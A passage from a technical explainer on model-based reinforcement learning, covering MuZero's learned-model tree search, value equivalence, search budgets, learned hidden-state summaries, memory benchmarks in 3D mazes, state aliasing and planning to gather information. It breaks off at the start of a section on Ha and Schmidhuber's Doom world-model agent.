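### Monte Carlo tree search with learned guidance

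Sparse sampling searches bad actions as thoroughly as good ones. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind POMCP, instead concentrates on branches that have scored well. It traditionally uses random actions to estimate a new node's value.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi, uses a neural network to limit the search. The network estimates each position's value, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game. It also gives each move a probability, called the *policy prior*, and the search tries likely moves first. If the prior leaves three plausible actions out of 18, there are 59,049 possible ten-step sequences instead of 3.6 × 10¹².

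AlphaZero needs the exact rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognize the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues replaced these rules inside the search with a learned model. Their program, MuZero, gets a list of legal moves for the current position only.

### How MuZero searches

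MuZero's model has three parts:

- The *representation function* turns recent observations into a latent state s⁰.
- The *dynamics function* takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
- The *prediction function* takes a latent state and outputs a policy prior and a value.

In Atari, the representation function receives the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. The frames contain about 885,000 numbers, and the latent state has 9,216. The earlier frames help with details that a single frame doesn't show, such as the direction of a moving ball, but MuZero does not keep a belief over hidden states. Schrittwieser and colleagues say their method does not directly address games such as poker.

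To choose an action, MuZero runs a fixed number of simulations. Each one has three stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from s⁰, follow the highest-scoring action at each node until reaching an action that the search hasn't tried there.
2. **Expansion.** Use the dynamics function to predict the reward and next latent state for that action. Add the new state to the tree, and use the prediction function to get its prior and value.
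3. **Backup.** Return along the path. For each action on it, add up the discounted rewards that followed and the discounted value of the new node, and include the total in the action's average.

The score of action a in latent state s is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average from the backups, P is the prior, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions in s. The factor c is 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653)/19,652), which stays close to 1.25 for small searches. MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, because Atari scores have no fixed range.

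The prior has a large effect when there are few simulations. After 49 simulations, an untried action with a prior of 20% has a bonus of 1.75, so the search would normally have tried it long before. With a prior of 1%, the bonus is only 0.09 after 49 simulations and 0.36 after 800. The action remains untried as long as another one has a higher score, so the search can miss a good action if its prior is too low.

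After the last simulation, MuZero picks an action at random, favoring those the search tried most often. Each simulation uses the dynamics function at most once, so a decision in Atari takes about 50 predicted steps, compared with the 1.5 million network predictions PETS makes for each half-cheetah decision.

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, a variant that searches over a sample of actions when they are continuous or too many to list. MuZero's original dynamics function predicts a single outcome for each action, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions later work on environments with random outcomes. *TransZero* (2025), another variant, uses transformer networks to expand the search tree in parallel instead of one node at a time.

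### Training without reconstructing observations

MuZero trains all three functions together on recorded play. It computes a latent state from the observations at time t, then applies the dynamics function five times using the actions that the agent really took. The loss is

Σ [ ℓʳ(u_(t+k), rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(z_(t+k), vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(π_(t+k), pᵏ) ] + a penalty on large weights

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 5. The three terms measure errors in the predicted reward, value and policy prior:

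- The reward target u is the reward that the agent received.
- The policy target π gives each action its share of the search's simulations at that time.
- The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus γ¹⁰ times the value that the search estimated ten steps later.

A search usually finds better actions than the policy prior alone. The policy target trains the prior to imitate the search, so the next search starts from a better prior.

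MuZero's loss, like TD-MPC2's, does not require the latent state to contain enough information to redraw the screen. The latent state can therefore omit details that don't affect play, such as stars twinkling in the background of a game.

The theory behind this is the *value equivalence principle* of Grimm and colleagues, which He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) summarize in *What model does MuZero learn?* It begins with a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states. A model is value equivalent for these sets if, for each policy π and function v, it correctly predicts

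E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k v(s_k) ]

when the agent follows π for k steps. The model's states can look nothing like the real ones as long as these sums are right.

The usefulness of such a model for planning depends on which policies it is correct for. If it is correct for only one policy, the planner can't use it to determine whether another would be better. To guarantee optimal planning, the model has to be correct for every deterministic policy. MuZero trains on data from its own past policies, so its training doesn't ensure that the model is correct for very different ones.

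### More search in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Without knowing the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its median score over 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and human testers score 100%. R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

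These results took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version called MuZero Reanalyze used 200 million frames, or about 39 days. It repeatedly searches old positions with its latest network, which gives it better training targets without new experience. Its median score was 731%, compared with 231% for Rainbow.

MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where human testers scored 4,753. As in the corridor, the player needs a long series of correct actions to reach the first reward.

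After training, the researchers varied the amount of search. In Go, MuZero searched for up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training. Its play kept improving and matched that of AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. In Atari, the average score rose only slightly, leveled off at around 100 simulations and then fell a little. The researchers suggest that the Atari models may be less accurate. MuZero also played Atari well when it chose actions from its prior alone, without search, so the prior had apparently learned much of what search could add.

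Search was more important during training than during testing. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero agents trained with more simulations per move improved faster, even though all used 50 when tested. An agent trained with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, still learned an effective policy.

### Separating the uses of search

MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose actions while collecting data and to choose actions after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much each use contributes in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They tested the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, a smaller version of Pac-Man, two Atari games and three simulated control tasks. The table gives median scores, where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the full MuZero.

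| Use of full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (training targets look one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came from using it during training, where it improved both the targets and the data, and the two effects added up. Limiting the search to a depth of two steps during training still gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go.

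At test time, search added a median of 7.4 percentage points across the seven tasks other than Go. Increasing the budget from its usual size to 625 simulations lowered the median by 4.7 points. Hamrick and colleagues suggest this may be because model errors compound. But when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, larger budgets raised the median by only about two points. Ms. Pac-Man's score more than doubled at 625 simulations, though the simulator also gave the search access to information that isn't on the screen, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

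The value estimates were another source of error. Hamrick and colleagues also tested breadth-first search, which tries every action whether or not the prior favors it, and performance collapsed even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a search with five simulations tries each action once and picks the one that leads to the highest estimated value. This did much worse than following the prior. The value network had little experience of what follows unlikely actions, so its estimates there were probably less reliable. Chang and colleagues saw a similar problem on the half-cheetah, where planning led MR.Q towards overvalued states.

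Search also did little to help agents adapt to new situations. In the small Pac-Man game, agents trained on up to 100 mazes gained only slightly from search in new mazes, and their scores dropped sharply when search used more than 125 simulations. Searching with the real simulator instead of the learned model helped more, but scores leveled off far below what agents would have scored if trained on the new mazes.

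Go and Acrobot were exceptions, where search at test time helped a lot. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular benchmarks may not require much sophisticated reasoning, so the small average gain partly reflects the choice of tasks.

They also trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct its observations. This version's model was slightly more accurate, but the pattern of results did not change.

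If search mainly helps during training, another training method might replace it. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero on Atari without deep search. Its agent learns a model as an additional training task but acts directly from its policy network, about as fast as a model-free agent.

### Learning from two simulations per move

A very small search can make MuZero's policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions whose rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and whose prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling an action from the prior gives an average reward of 0.2, but a search that tries only the two most likely actions gets 0. Training the prior on the results of this search then makes the best action even less likely.

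Their solution is to choose the candidates at random:

1. For each action, draw a random number from a Gumbel distribution and add it to the logarithm of the action's prior probability.
2. Simulate the n actions with the highest sums.
3. To each of these sums, add a term that increases with the action's simulated value, and choose the action with the highest total.

The first two steps are equivalent to drawing n different actions from the prior, and the action with the highest sum is an ordinary random draw from the prior. The third step can replace this action only with one of higher value. So if the simulated values are correct, the chosen action is on average at least as good as one drawn from the prior. In the example, two simulations include the good action 49% of the time. If simulated values count heavily enough, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

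When simulations outnumber candidates, the method divides the simulations into rounds. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it runs a total of 50 across all 16, drops the worse half, runs another 50 across the remaining eight, and continues until one is left.

In 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. Every agent used 800 simulations per move when tested, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can play Go well with two. In Ms. Pac-Man, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with four or fewer simulations, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with two. In full-size Go with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as ordinary MuZero.

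### Where MuZero's model is wrong

He et al. measured the error in MuZero's learned model by comparing the total discounted reward it predicted for a series of actions with the real total. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic and fully observable.

The error for each agent's own policy was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with more steps, even within the five or ten steps the model was trained for. The model therefore wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data.

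The researchers then evaluated every possible action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate policies from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies, so searching with an early model might not identify a better policy as better even if the search found one. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

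To see how these errors affect planning, the researchers replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model. They searched with either the learned model or the real one, using MuZero's prior or a uniform prior.

| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, MuZero's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Partly worked, but far worse than the real model | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
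| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the prior alone |

Even where search improved on the prior, the gain was small compared with what the real model allowed. Besides saving time, the prior seems to keep the search close to the data the model was trained on, because it imitates the agent's past choices. In Cart Pole, the learned model made smaller errors on the paths that the search explored with MuZero's prior than on those it explored with the uniform prior.

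This test understates how well MuZero performs in practice, because the full agent has a value network. With that network, search performed substantially better than the prior throughout training in all three environments. He et al. therefore can't say how much of the usual gain comes from the model and how much from the value estimates. They speculate that the model may mainly help the network represent values and policies better, which would fit Muesli's success without deep search.

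The Go results don't contradict these findings. MuZero's long searches in Go also used its prior, so the results don't show how accurate the model is for moves to which the prior gives low probability.

### Choosing how much to search

These studies used agents developed between 2019 and 2022. Newer work still finds that larger searches aren't always worth the extra compute. But search after training helps considerably in several games, so the newer work doesn't support a general rule that it adds little.

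During training, more simulations per move leave less computation for playing moves and updating the network. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested AlphaZero in 9×9 Go with a fixed total number of simulator calls, between 200 million and 800 million. With 200 million calls, eight simulations per move allow 25 million moves, while 64 allow about three million. Among budgets from two to 64 simulations per move, around eight was the most efficient. Ordinary MuZero had failed to learn the same game with 16 simulations per move, so the best budget depends on the agent as well as the game. Even with its best budget, AlphaZero did considerably worse than the paper's own method, KLENT.

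An agent's search rule can matter more than the number of simulations it runs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compared search rules in three small games with hidden information, measuring exploitability, or how much a perfect opponent could gain against the agent. In Leduc Poker, increasing the budget from 20 to 1,000 simulations reduced exploitability from 2.11 to 1.52 under PUCT, the type of selection rule that MuZero uses. A newly discovered rule reached 1.41 with 100 simulations. In Liar's Dice, the new rule was only slightly better than PUCT when both used 1,000 simulations (0.566 compared with 0.570).

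An agent can also change its budget from one decision to the next. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which time passes while the agent plans. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the agent can run 32 simulations per frame and chooses to search for one to four frames. During a longer search, it acts from its policy network. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board doesn't change during a search, but every simulation uses some of the player's clock time. A small network sets the budget based on the current situation, and running it takes far less time than a search. The table compares this adaptive budget with the best fixed budget for each game.

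| Game | Best fixed budget | Learned choice of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| Speed Hex (expected score per game) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (expected score per game) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, every budget averaged 32 simulations per frame, so the improvement came from using the simulations at better times. The best time to search longer depended on the game. In Pac-Man, the agent reacted immediately when a ghost was near and searched longer when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it acted quickly on an almost empty board and usually searched longer on a crowded one, where a badly placed piece does more damage.

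Muppidi and colleagues used an exact simulator and left learned models such as MuZero's to future work. *World models* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of such models for robots and vehicles, also treats deciding how far to simulate, and whether the result justifies the computation, as problems that still need better solutions. With a learned model, searching longer can make the chosen action worse as well as delay it. An agent that chooses its own search budget would therefore also have to learn where its model is reliable.

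## Learned estimates of hidden states in mazes and behind obstacles

MuZero chooses its Atari actions from the last 32 frames, which are usually enough to show where a ball is heading. They would not be enough for a maze agent that has to return to a red cube it passed 500 steps ago. That agent needs a summary of its whole history. The agent in the tiger problem could compute an exact belief because it knew the rules, but the maze agent has to learn the rules and the summary together from observations and rewards.

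Sometimes a short window of observations is enough. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) gives the example of a rotating point when the agent sees only its horizontal position. Suppose the point moves around a circle of radius 1, turning 30 degrees counterclockwise at each step. When the agent sees a position of 0, the next position is −0.5 if the point is at the top of the circle and 0.5 if it is at the bottom. The current observation is therefore not enough to predict the next one, but two successive observations determine all the later ones. In a maze, no fixed number of recent images is enough, because the agent may need something it saw at any earlier time.

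### What a summary has to predict

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems*, define what a good summary must do. Let h be the agent's history and z a summary computed from it. The summary is an *information state* if two conditions hold for every history and action:

1. The expected reward is the same given z as given h.
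2. The probabilities of the summary's next value are the same given z as given h.

An agent that plans with an information state can do as well as one that plans with its entire history. The belief in a POMDP is an information state. In the tiger problem, so is the number of growls heard from the left minus the number heard from the right. Some information states don't depend on the probabilities in the environment's rules. For example, if a machine wears out unobserved between inspections, the agent only needs to know its condition after the last inspection and the time since then, however fast it wears.

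Both conditions are necessary. A summary that never changes predicts itself perfectly but contains no information about rewards. If a maze agent's summary leaves out the red cube's location, the summary fails the second condition just before the agent turns the last corner, because the full history would predict that the cube is about to come into view and the summary would not. But a summary doesn't have to predict every observation, so it can ignore a screen of static that has no effect on rewards.

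A learned summary meets the conditions only approximately. Suppose the expected reward is never off by more than ε, and the predicted distribution of the next summary is never further than δ from the true one. The best policy for the learned summary then loses at most

2(ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy that uses the full history. If δ is a Wasserstein distance, ρ is the largest change in estimated value per unit of distance between two summaries. With a discount of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε and δ both 0.01, the bound is about 4 out of a possible 100 when ρ is 1, and about 22 when ρ is 10. Small errors in the summary are therefore most dangerous where they make a large difference to value.

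Subramanian and colleagues train neural networks to reduce a weighted sum of ε² and δ². This lowers the average error on the histories in the data, but the bound requires a limit on the error for every history.

*Predictive state representations* are an older way to build a summary without naming any hidden states. A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. The summary is a list of predictions for a few tests, chosen so that the agent can calculate the prediction for any other test from them. In the tiger problem, an agent that is 85% sure the tiger is on the left expects a left growl with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. From that number, it can calculate that two left growls in a row have a probability of 0.62. If the calculation is linear, a POMDP with n states needs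 at most n tests. The agent can check each prediction by carrying out the test. However, Subramanian and colleagues note that a summary that predicts all observations doesn't necessarily predict rewards.

### The recurrent state-space model

PlaNet, which plans with the cross-entropy method, and the Dreamer agents, which train a policy on imagined experience, learn their summaries with a *recurrent state-space model*, or RSSM. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the version in DreamerV3. At each time t it has a memory vector h_t and a random latent z_t (h is now a vector of fixed size instead of the full history). After each action, the model does the following:

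1. It computes the new memory h_t from the previous memory, latent and action. This step involves no randomness.
2. It predicts a distribution over the latent from the memory alone. This is the *prior*, p(z_t | h_t).
3. When the image x_t arrives, an encoder network outputs a second distribution that takes the image into account. This is the *posterior*, q(z_t | h_t, x_t).
4. It draws z_t from the posterior. Other networks use h_t and z_t to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

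In a rollout there are no new images, so the model draws each latent from the prior. The prior must therefore learn to predict what the encoder would have found. The training loss at each step is

L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred is the negative log probability of the actual image, reward and continuation. The other two terms equal max(1, KL[q ‖ p]), where KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q(z) ln(q(z)/p(z)) measures how much the image changed the predicted distribution. L_dyn adjusts the prior p to match the posterior q. L_rep adjusts the posterior to be easier to predict, and its low weight keeps it from removing too much information. Neither term affects training when the KL divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Without this floor, the model could reduce its loss by making the latent trivial to predict and nearly useless.

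The steps resemble Bayes' rule, which also predicts the next state and then corrects the prediction with an observation. But Bayes' rule calculates the correction from known probabilities, while the encoder outputs its answer directly, with no guarantee that it is right. An exact belief also keeps a probability for every hidden state. The RSSM passes on only one sampled latent and a fixed-size memory, so that memory has to hold any uncertainty about which room the cube is in. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats the learned state as an approximation to a belief, whose accuracy depends on the model's capacity and data.

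The approximation also affects long forecasts. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (2026) compares two ways to generate a possible future from a rounded belief. The first updates the belief after each generated output, so rounding errors add up. The second draws a hidden state once and simulates from it, as POMCP does. An RSSM rollout is closer to the first, since each sampled latent changes the memory used for the next prediction.

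### How a model loses facts it will need

Training on short sequences is one cause. Suppose the model trains on sequences of 64 steps, and the agent sees a cube at step 10 and needs to remember it at step 500. No training sequence contains both steps, so the error at step 500 can't train the network to store the cube at step 10. *Truncated backpropagation through time* helps by starting each sequence with the memory left over from the previous one. The error can then train the network to keep and use what is already in memory, but it still doesn't reach the step where the network should have stored the cube.

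The loss can also be too weak to make the model remember a small detail. Suppose the agent has forgotten whether the cube in the next room is red or blue, so the prior gives each color a probability of 50%. When the image shows the cube, its color adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. If everything else in the image is predictable, the total stays below the threshold of 1 nat, and L_dyn doesn't train the model to remember the color. The reconstruction loss doesn't help much either, because the decoder uses a latent that already includes information from the new image.

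Other models lose information by predicting a single future. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) predicts the latent representation of a future image instead of its pixels, and is usually trained to minimize squared error. Suppose a fridge is outside the camera's view, with a 30% probability of being on the left (−1) and a 70% probability of being on the right (+1). The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.4, which matches neither position. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, in which the model memorizes the fridge's position in its training data and predicts the same position in a kitchen where the fridge is somewhere else. The paper replaces the single prediction with a network that turns random noise into different possible futures.

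### Memory tests in mazes

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduces Memory Maze, which is designed to test memory separately from other skills. Each episode takes place in a new random maze with colored objects. The agent sees only what is in front of it, and the border of its image shows the color of the current target. Reaching that object earns 1 point and brings up a new target. An agent with perfect memory would need to explore the maze only once and could then take the shortest path to every target. An episode lasts 1,000 steps in the smallest mazes and 4,000 in the largest, which have six objects.

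*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) compares three kinds of memory in Dreamer-family agents. DreamerV3 uses a recurrent network, trained here with truncated backpropagation through time. TWISTER uses a transformer, which can access earlier steps directly. R2I (Recall to Imagine) uses a state-space model, a sequence model designed to carry information over long sequences. The table gives average scores per episode after 100 million training steps unless otherwise noted.

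| Player | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to every target | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| DreamerV3 (recurrent) | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| TWISTER (transformer) | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |
| R2I (state-space) | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| R2I, 400 million steps | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I, 400 million steps, with test-time training | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |

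All three agents beat the human score in the smallest mazes. In the largest mazes, DreamerV3 did worse than IMPALA, a model-free agent that scored 18.5 after the same amount of training. With 400 million steps, R2I beat the human score on the three smaller sizes, as *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) had already found, but not on the largest. No architecture was best everywhere, and four times as much experience doubled R2I's score in the largest mazes, so the amount of training matters as well as the type of memory.

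The last row shows the method that Burchi's group proposes, in which the agent keeps training during the test. At each step, it updates its world model and policy on recent experience from the current maze mixed with old training data, so the network's weights also store facts about this maze. When the episode ends, the agent goes back to its original weights. The benefit grows as the agent sees more of the maze. After 4,000 steps in the largest mazes, R2I was earning rewards 53.7% faster with the extra training than without it. Its predictions also stayed accurate for longer. Without the extra training, their errors grew rapidly after about 20 predicted steps.

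To test whether vision was the problem, Burchi's group built a flat version of the maze in which the agent sees the 3×3 cells around it from above. On the largest size, DreamerV3 scored 46, TWISTER 72 and R2I 172, compared with 201 for a human. Test-time training raised these scores to 185, 240 and 244. The same number of updates on old data alone made almost no difference, so the gain came from experience in the current maze. But test-time training is slow. One episode in the largest 3D mazes took R2I about 39 minutes, or more than half a second per step.

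The agent in *Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead stores landmarks explicitly, as a list of target locations. It uses separate networks to detect objects and track its own movement. During a rollout, it updates the target's direction and distance after every imagined step, and uses them to predict rewards as well as to choose actions and estimate values.

| Use of the stored landmarks | 13×13 score after 1 million steps |
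|---|---|
| Only as part of the observation | 14.2 |
| Also updated in rollouts, for actions and values | 23.4 |
| Also updated in rollouts, for actions, values and rewards | 30.4 |

The agent's score depended heavily on updating the memory during rollouts. In 9×9 mazes, giving the reward predictor a landmark position that stayed fixed during the rollout lowered the score from 17.2 to 12.1. If a cube is three meters ahead and the agent imagines walking two meters towards it, a fixed memory still puts the cube three meters away instead of one.

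An unmodified DreamerV3 scored only 2.9 after a million steps in the 13×13 mazes, but the comparison is not entirely even because Li and colleagues trained the detection and tracking networks beforehand with labels from the simulator, and the million steps don't include this training. The score of 30.4 is also well below what R2I reached with 100 times as much experience.

### Places that leave the view in video models

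Interactive video models generate each new view in response to a user's movements. If the user looks away from a building and then looks back, the building should still be there. This is hard to measure, since two frames can also look alike when the camera has barely moved.

*R2M-Bench* (2026) compares each pair of frames from a revisit with two other comparisons from the same video, so a model gets no credit for frames that are equally similar throughout. It applies 300 tests to seven models, combining 100 scenes with three routes that leave a place and return. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) also measures most similarities relative to a baseline. On 10-second videos, its model had a relative score of 3.92 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares images pixel by pixel. This is evidence of some memory over a few seconds, but a 10-second test can't show whether a place would look the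 same after several minutes.

A model may also fail a revisit for reasons other than forgetting. *SceneMemBench* (2026) tests models in two ways. In one, the model receives the real frames until shortly before the return and generates the rest. In the other, it starts from a single view and generates the whole trip. A model that passes only the first test can use a correct history, so it more likely fails the second because errors build up in its own frames. The benchmark also includes returns from a new viewpoint, where copying an old frame is not enough.

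### One image, different outcomes

Consistent images are still not enough for planning. Suppose a robot tries to push a block hidden behind a screen. It may hit the block, miss it or move it out of reach, and the camera image looks the same in each case. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term *state aliasing* for situations that differ in reality but not in the model's internal state. The observations may not show the difference, or the model may have lost it during compression or failed to combine the observations correctly over time.

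Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, study a case that matters for choosing actions. If two action sequences produce similar images but different outcomes, a model trained to predict images has little reason to keep them apart. A planner that uses the model may then be unable to tell a good push from a useless one. Their method adds the following steps to the training of an RSSM:

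1. From a point in a recorded history, choose 64 alternative action sequences.
2. Simulate each one for eight steps in the learned model, without new observations.
3. Label each sequence with its real outcome, such as where the hidden block ends up. These labels come from the simulator.
4. Train the model to give similar internal representations to sequences with the same outcome and different ones to sequences with different outcomes.

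For each simulated sequence, the extra loss is

−ln [ Σ_same e^(sim/τ) / Σ_all e^(sim/τ) ]

where sim is the similarity to another sequence, τ is 0.07, and the sums run over the sequences with the same outcome and over all the sequences in the comparison. Suppose there is one of each kind, and both have a similarity of 0.9. The loss is then ln 2 = 0.69. If the similarity to the sequence with a different outcome falls to 0.7, the loss drops to 0.06.

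For its comparisons, the method looks for sequences that start from the same belief, that produce similar images despite different outcomes, or that have different predicted values even though the model reconstructs their images well. At test time the agent needs no outcome labels, and it uses model predictive control with 512 candidate sequences of 12 actions.

Zhou and Zhang tested this on three simulated tasks. In Occluded Push, a robot pushes an object that may be hidden. In Aliased Maze, different corridors look almost identical. In Deferred Kitchen, early actions determine whether later steps are possible, often without any visible sign. The last column gives the share of failures in Deferred Kitchen that came from model exploitation.

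| Method | Occluded Push, success | Aliased Maze, success | Deferred Kitchen, return | Failures from model exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM trained mainly on reconstruction | 47.8% | 52.4% | 43.2 | 31.5% |
| Dreamer-style | 62.9% | 65.7% | 59.4 | 20.9% |
| TD-MPC-style | 65.1% | 67.3% | 62.8 | 18.4% |
| Counterfactual model | 74.6% | 78.9% | 72.3 | 9.7% |

Most of the improvement depended on difficult comparisons. Choosing comparisons at random gave a success rate of 68.1% on Occluded Push, only three points above the TD-MPC-style agent. Removing only the pairs that looked alike but ended differently gave 67.5%.

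The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from the new loss and how much from the outcome labels, which the other agents didn't have. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that a fair test would give the same labels to a TD-MPC-style agent. The experiments also used only simulated tasks. On a real robot, the labels would have to come from object trackers, touch sensors or people. The new method took about 24 hours to train, twice as long as the others.

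### Acting in order to see

Better memory doesn't help with something the agent has never seen. A robot that doesn't know where the fridge is may have to turn around first, just as the agent in the tiger problem has to listen. But many planners, including the one Zhou and Zhang use, score fixed sequences of actions. These scores can give looking little or no value, because the later actions in a fixed sequence can't change in response to what the agent sees.

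If the fridge is equally likely to be on the left or the right, looking first makes every fixed plan worse, because the later actions can't depend on what the robot sees. Replanning doesn't help, as in Murphy's example of a planner that fixes both its moves in advance, because the robot never takes the first look.

A Dreamer agent can in principle learn to look, because its policy chooses each imagined action from the current latent state. If half of its rollouts reveal the fridge on the left and half on the right, policies that look first will receive more imagined reward. This works only if the model represents both possibilities and, once a rollout reveals one location, keeps that location fixed in later steps. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, observe that agents such as PETS, PlaNet and Dreamer use uncertainty mainly to avoid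 exploiting model errors and don't seek out places where the model is uncertain.

Their own planner adds the expected information about the model's weights to the score of a plan. In its tenth episode of practice, the agent kept a pendulum upright for 75% of the steps. Without the information terms, the agent didn't reach the goal in that episode, although a random policy did. This kind of exploration helps an agent learn how its environment works, but an agent that knows exactly how kitchens and cameras work still has to look for the fridge in each new kitchen.

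Feng and colleagues give their planner a bonus for uncertainty about what it will see. For each action sequence, the model generates ten possible futures, and the bonus increases with the variance between them. They tested the planner in simulated kitchens, where the robot had to drive to a fridge. The table shows successes for two levels of visibility at the start.

| Planner | Less than half of the fridge visible | At least 95% visible |
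|---|---|---|
| One predicted future (LeWorldModel) | 0 of 6 | 10 of 22 |
| Several futures, no bonus | 1 of 6 | 21 of 22 |
| Several futures, with bonus | 5 of 6 | 19 of 22 |

The bonus seems to help when the fridge is hidden, though six episodes are very few. When the fridge was already visible, the bonus did not help and may have distracted the robot slightly. The variance measures how unpredictable the view is, even if the view would not help the robot choose its next action, so this bonus can also suffer from the noisy-television problem.

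A planner that works with beliefs can instead calculate what a look is worth for the task. *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for a robot that has to pick up a requested object. Before grasping, the robot can remove a cover or move its camera, and the planner considers up to three such actions together with what each might reveal. Apart from the cost of the movement itself, grasping object g costs

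[1 − b(g)] + 0.5 · b(g) · [1 − p]

where b(g) is the probability that g is the right object and p is the chance that the grasp succeeds. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates and p is 0.9. Grasping one immediately costs 0.525. If a look would make the robot 95% sure of one or the other, the expected cost falls to about 0.1, so the look is worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.43.

This calculation needs a list of possible situations and a model of what the robot would observe in each. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) combines such planning with learned models. Its agent plans with a belief represented as a set of sampled states. The researchers can compare this belief with the true hidden state to check the agent's inferences. They could not check an RSSM's latent state as directly, because its numbers have no fixed meaning.

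## Policies trained inside a learned model, from Doom to Minecraft

*Dream-MPC* reports that TD-MPC2's planner makes 9,216 predictions before each action: six rounds of 512 action sequences, each three steps long. An agent can avoid this search by training a policy on imagined experience beforehand. It then runs its latest observation through a network once for each action.

Training a policy inside a learned model moves the computation to training and changes the effect of the model's errors. A planner that relies on a wrong prediction chooses better as soon as the model improves, whereas a policy trained on the same prediction keeps choosing badly until it is retrained. The policy also has many chances to find such errors, because it repeatedly tries actions in the model during training, which reinforces whatever scores well.

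### A Doom agent that prevented fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy entirely inside a model of one scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across the room shoot fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. Its score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The procedure was as follows:

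1. Record 10,000 games played with random actions.
2. Train a network to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
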